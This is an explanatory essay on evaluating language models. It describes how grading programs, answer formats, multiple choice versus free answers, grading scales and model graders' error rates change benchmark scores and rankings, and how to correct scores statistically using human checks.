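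The original program compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word, and took the most likely letter as its answer. Stanford's HELM required the model to write the letter. If the model's most likely next word was "Zygote" but B was the most likely of the four letters, the original program would take B as the answer and HELM would mark the model wrong. The third program, the Harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

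| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B came first under the Harness and third under the other two programs. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the options, so grading may not explain the whole difference. The Harness's developers later changed it to match the original program. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how Stanford CRFM retested the major models with nearly uniform prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

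The same leaderboard also had trouble grading mathematics. Models had to end their solutions with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In the discussion thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user asked about a suspiciously low score, and the leaderboard's staff replied that correct answers in any other format didn't count.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced the matching program and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The old program couldn't find an answer inside a box, which is how DeepSeek's models usually wrote theirs, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. With the new one, models got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, Qwen's more than doubled theirs, and the top 20 in mathematics changed completely. The announcement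 gives many examples of correct answers that the old program had rejected, but it doesn't count wrong answers that the looser matching might accept.

### Multiple choice against free answers

Multiple choice avoids most of these problems, but the options contain clues to the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options.

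Chandak and colleagues then compared multiple choice with free answers. For free answers, a model saw only the question and wrote its own answer, and a second model decided whether that answer matched the key. A program can reliably check free answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, so they used its marks as the standard. The table shows how closely other methods' marks for individual problems agreed with the program's, using a measure much like kappa. The tested model was Qwen2.5-7B.

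| Method | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |
| A very small model compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| The tested model picks one option | 0.26 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching free answers with the key. But the agreement between the two methods was only 0.43. Judging options separately often credited the model on problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options and failed it on others that it could, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

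No program can reliably check free-form answers to MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so people graded answers from four leading models. Recent models that graded with the answer key agreed with these people about as well as the people agreed with each other. Strong models that graded without the key did worse, and in more than 80% of their errors they passed answers that people had failed. The people also graded by comparing answers with the key, so the experiment shows only that models can match answers to a key about as well as people can.

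Removing the answer options changed the ranking of the 17 models compared. Claude 3.5 Haiku and two of OpenAI's smaller models rose, while several open models fell. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points. Replacing the model that did the matching left the ranking very stable, so most of the reordering probably came from removing the options. Many of the original questions made no sense without their options or had several good answers. Excluding those questions cut the set by more than half and shifted the rest towards science and mathematics.

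*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with six chatbots that could search the web. The researchers asked the chatbots about facts in BBC articles published that day, once with five answer options and once without. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three model graders marked the free-text answers. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the free-text answers, and the six chatbots ranked in the same order with or without options.

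Lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. If a chatbot knows the answers to 71% of the questions and guesses blindly among five options on the other 29%, its score rises by about 6 points, to 77%. The other 10 points must come from other help the options give, such as letting the chatbot rule some of them out. Options can also show which source the question is based on. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language reports gave 10–12%. A chatbot that had read both might pick 7% from a list but write "10–12%" when given no options, and a grader comparing that with the key would mark it wrong.

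Both experiments change the model's task as well as the grading, since writing an answer is harder than recognising one, so the size of the drop in scores doesn't measure grading error. Suzgun and colleagues' six chatbots scored between 69% and 96% in the main test, and the weakest also lost the most when the answer options were removed (22 points, compared with 11 for Gemini 3 Pro). Losses like these widen the gaps between models without changing their order, which helps explain why the two experiments affected rankings differently.

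### A different grader or a different scale

Replacing one model grader with another often makes little difference when they pass or fail work against clear requirements. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks from researchers' work, used graders from DeepSeek and Qwen on the same material. Of the 8,110 checks that DeepSeek passed, Qwen failed 67. The change of grader mainly reordered neighbouring models in the rankings. No human has yet independently marked the disputed cases. Sunkavalli's graders disagreed far more on essays, which have no answer key.

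The grading scale also affects how closely human and model graders agree. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They could use fractions, so 3.7 out of 5 could express the same opinion as 74 out of 100. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure of agreement also falls when one group is consistently stricter than the other.

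I wouldn't adopt the 0–5 scale everywhere on this evidence. The differences are small for 150 items, and the best scale varied by task. It was 0–10 for open-ended chatbot answers and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The six men in the group agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), so part of the dip at 0–10 may come from them. It's safer to conclude that a mark of 4 out of 5 isn't interchangeable with a mark of 80 out of 100, especially for open-ended work.

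### When grading errors reverse a ranking

A small difference in the grader's sensitivity between two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 78%, and the grader rejects every wrong answer. If the grader accepts 92% of A's correct answers and 97% of B's, A's observed score is 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.736, and B's is 0.78 × 0.97 = 0.757.

If no wrong answers pass, B overtakes A whenever

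s_B / s_A > a_A / a_B

Here a is each model's true accuracy and s is the grader's sensitivity to its answers. The right-hand side is 0.80/0.78, or about 1.026, so B needs a sensitivity of only 94.4% to match A's graded score. False-pass rates have to differ more to have the same effect, because strong models give few wrong answers. If the grader passed 95% of both models' correct answers and 5% of A's wrong answers, it would have to pass more than 13% of B's wrong answers to put B ahead.

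Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The first scored 0.3 points higher than the second when graded against the answer key, but 4.6 points lower when graded by a third model, Mistral Large.

### Correcting a score

To correct a score for grader error, an evaluator first estimates s and f. Suppose people check 200 answers and find 160 correct and 40 wrong. The grader passed 152 of the 160, so s = 0.95, and 4 of the 40, so the false-pass rate is f = 0.10. The evaluator then rearranges the formula for the observed score:

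a = (observed − f) / (s − f)

If the grader passed 76% of all the answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.76 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.66/0.85, or 0.776.

The corrected score is less certain than it looks, because s and f come from samples. With n answers marked by the grader, m₁ checked answers that were correct and m₀ that were wrong, its variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + a² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − a)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

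where p is the observed score. If the grader marked 1,000 answers, the 95% margin is about five points either way, from 0.73 to 0.83. Having the grader mark a million answers would reduce the margin only to about four points, since the 200 human checks would remain the bottleneck.

Even without a model grader, people's marks on those 200 answers would give a margin of about 5.5 points, so the 1,000 automated marks in this example improve the estimate only slightly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares correcting a grader's marks with using people's marks directly. Even if automated marks were free and unlimited, correction would take fewer human checks in only 6 of 56 pairings of a tested model and a grader on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a harder test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, compared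 with about 80% if it had passed every answer. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's marks to measure GPT-5.5's accuracy would take four times as many human checks as using people's marks directly.

Choi and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They grouped answers by the tested model's confidence and checked a random sample from each group, with the sample proportional to the group's size. With 200 checks, the typical error was about 2.5 points. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the method uses it only to group the answers.

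Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on votes from Arena and likewise found that none beat a direct sample of human votes. When they corrected GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

It is also hard to estimate f for a strong model, because it gives few wrong answers. If people had found only three wrong answers in the example above, the corrected accuracy would be 0.80, 0.69 or 0.33, depending on whether the grader had passed none, one or two of them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it corrected a grader's verdicts on whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For films, the correction relied on three labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

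### Borrowed and mistaken checks

Checking one model's answers and applying the same correction to other models saves work, but it fails when the grader's error rates differ between models. In the earlier example, correcting both scores with A's sensitivity of 0.92 gives 0.80 for A and 0.82 for B, which leaves B ahead by slightly more than before. Correcting each score with that model's own sensitivity gives the true values, 0.80 for A and 0.78 for B.

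The damage grows as s − f shrinks, because the correction divides by that difference. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Fiedler measured the difference at only 0.09 when Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one correction to both models on these questions gave the wrong one a confident lead. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before sharing a correction, which removes much of the saving.

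The formula also depends on the human checks being correct. Suppose the real values are a = 0.776, s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, but the checkers give the wrong verdict on 5% of answers, independently of the grader. Some of the answers they mark wrong are actually right, and the grader passes most of those, so its false-pass rate appears to be 23% instead of 10%. The corrected accuracy is then 0.749, which is further from the true 0.776 than the uncorrected 0.76. More checks of the same quality would narrow the margin of error around 0.749 but would not remove this bias.

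Evaluators can allow for such errors if they know how often the checkers make them, and Choi and colleagues include an extension for imperfect human checks. But measuring the checkers' errors requires better evidence than the checkers had. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues used MMLU-Pro's answer key instead of human checkers, so they treated any wrong answers in the key as correct.

Mistakes that the checkers share with the grader are worse, because nothing in the data reveals them. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are true, 20% are obviously wrong and 10% repeat a plausible falsehood that both the checkers and the grader accept. The grader and the checkers pass the same 80% of answers, so the estimates are s = 1 and f = 0, and the corrected accuracy is 0.80 instead of the true 0.70.
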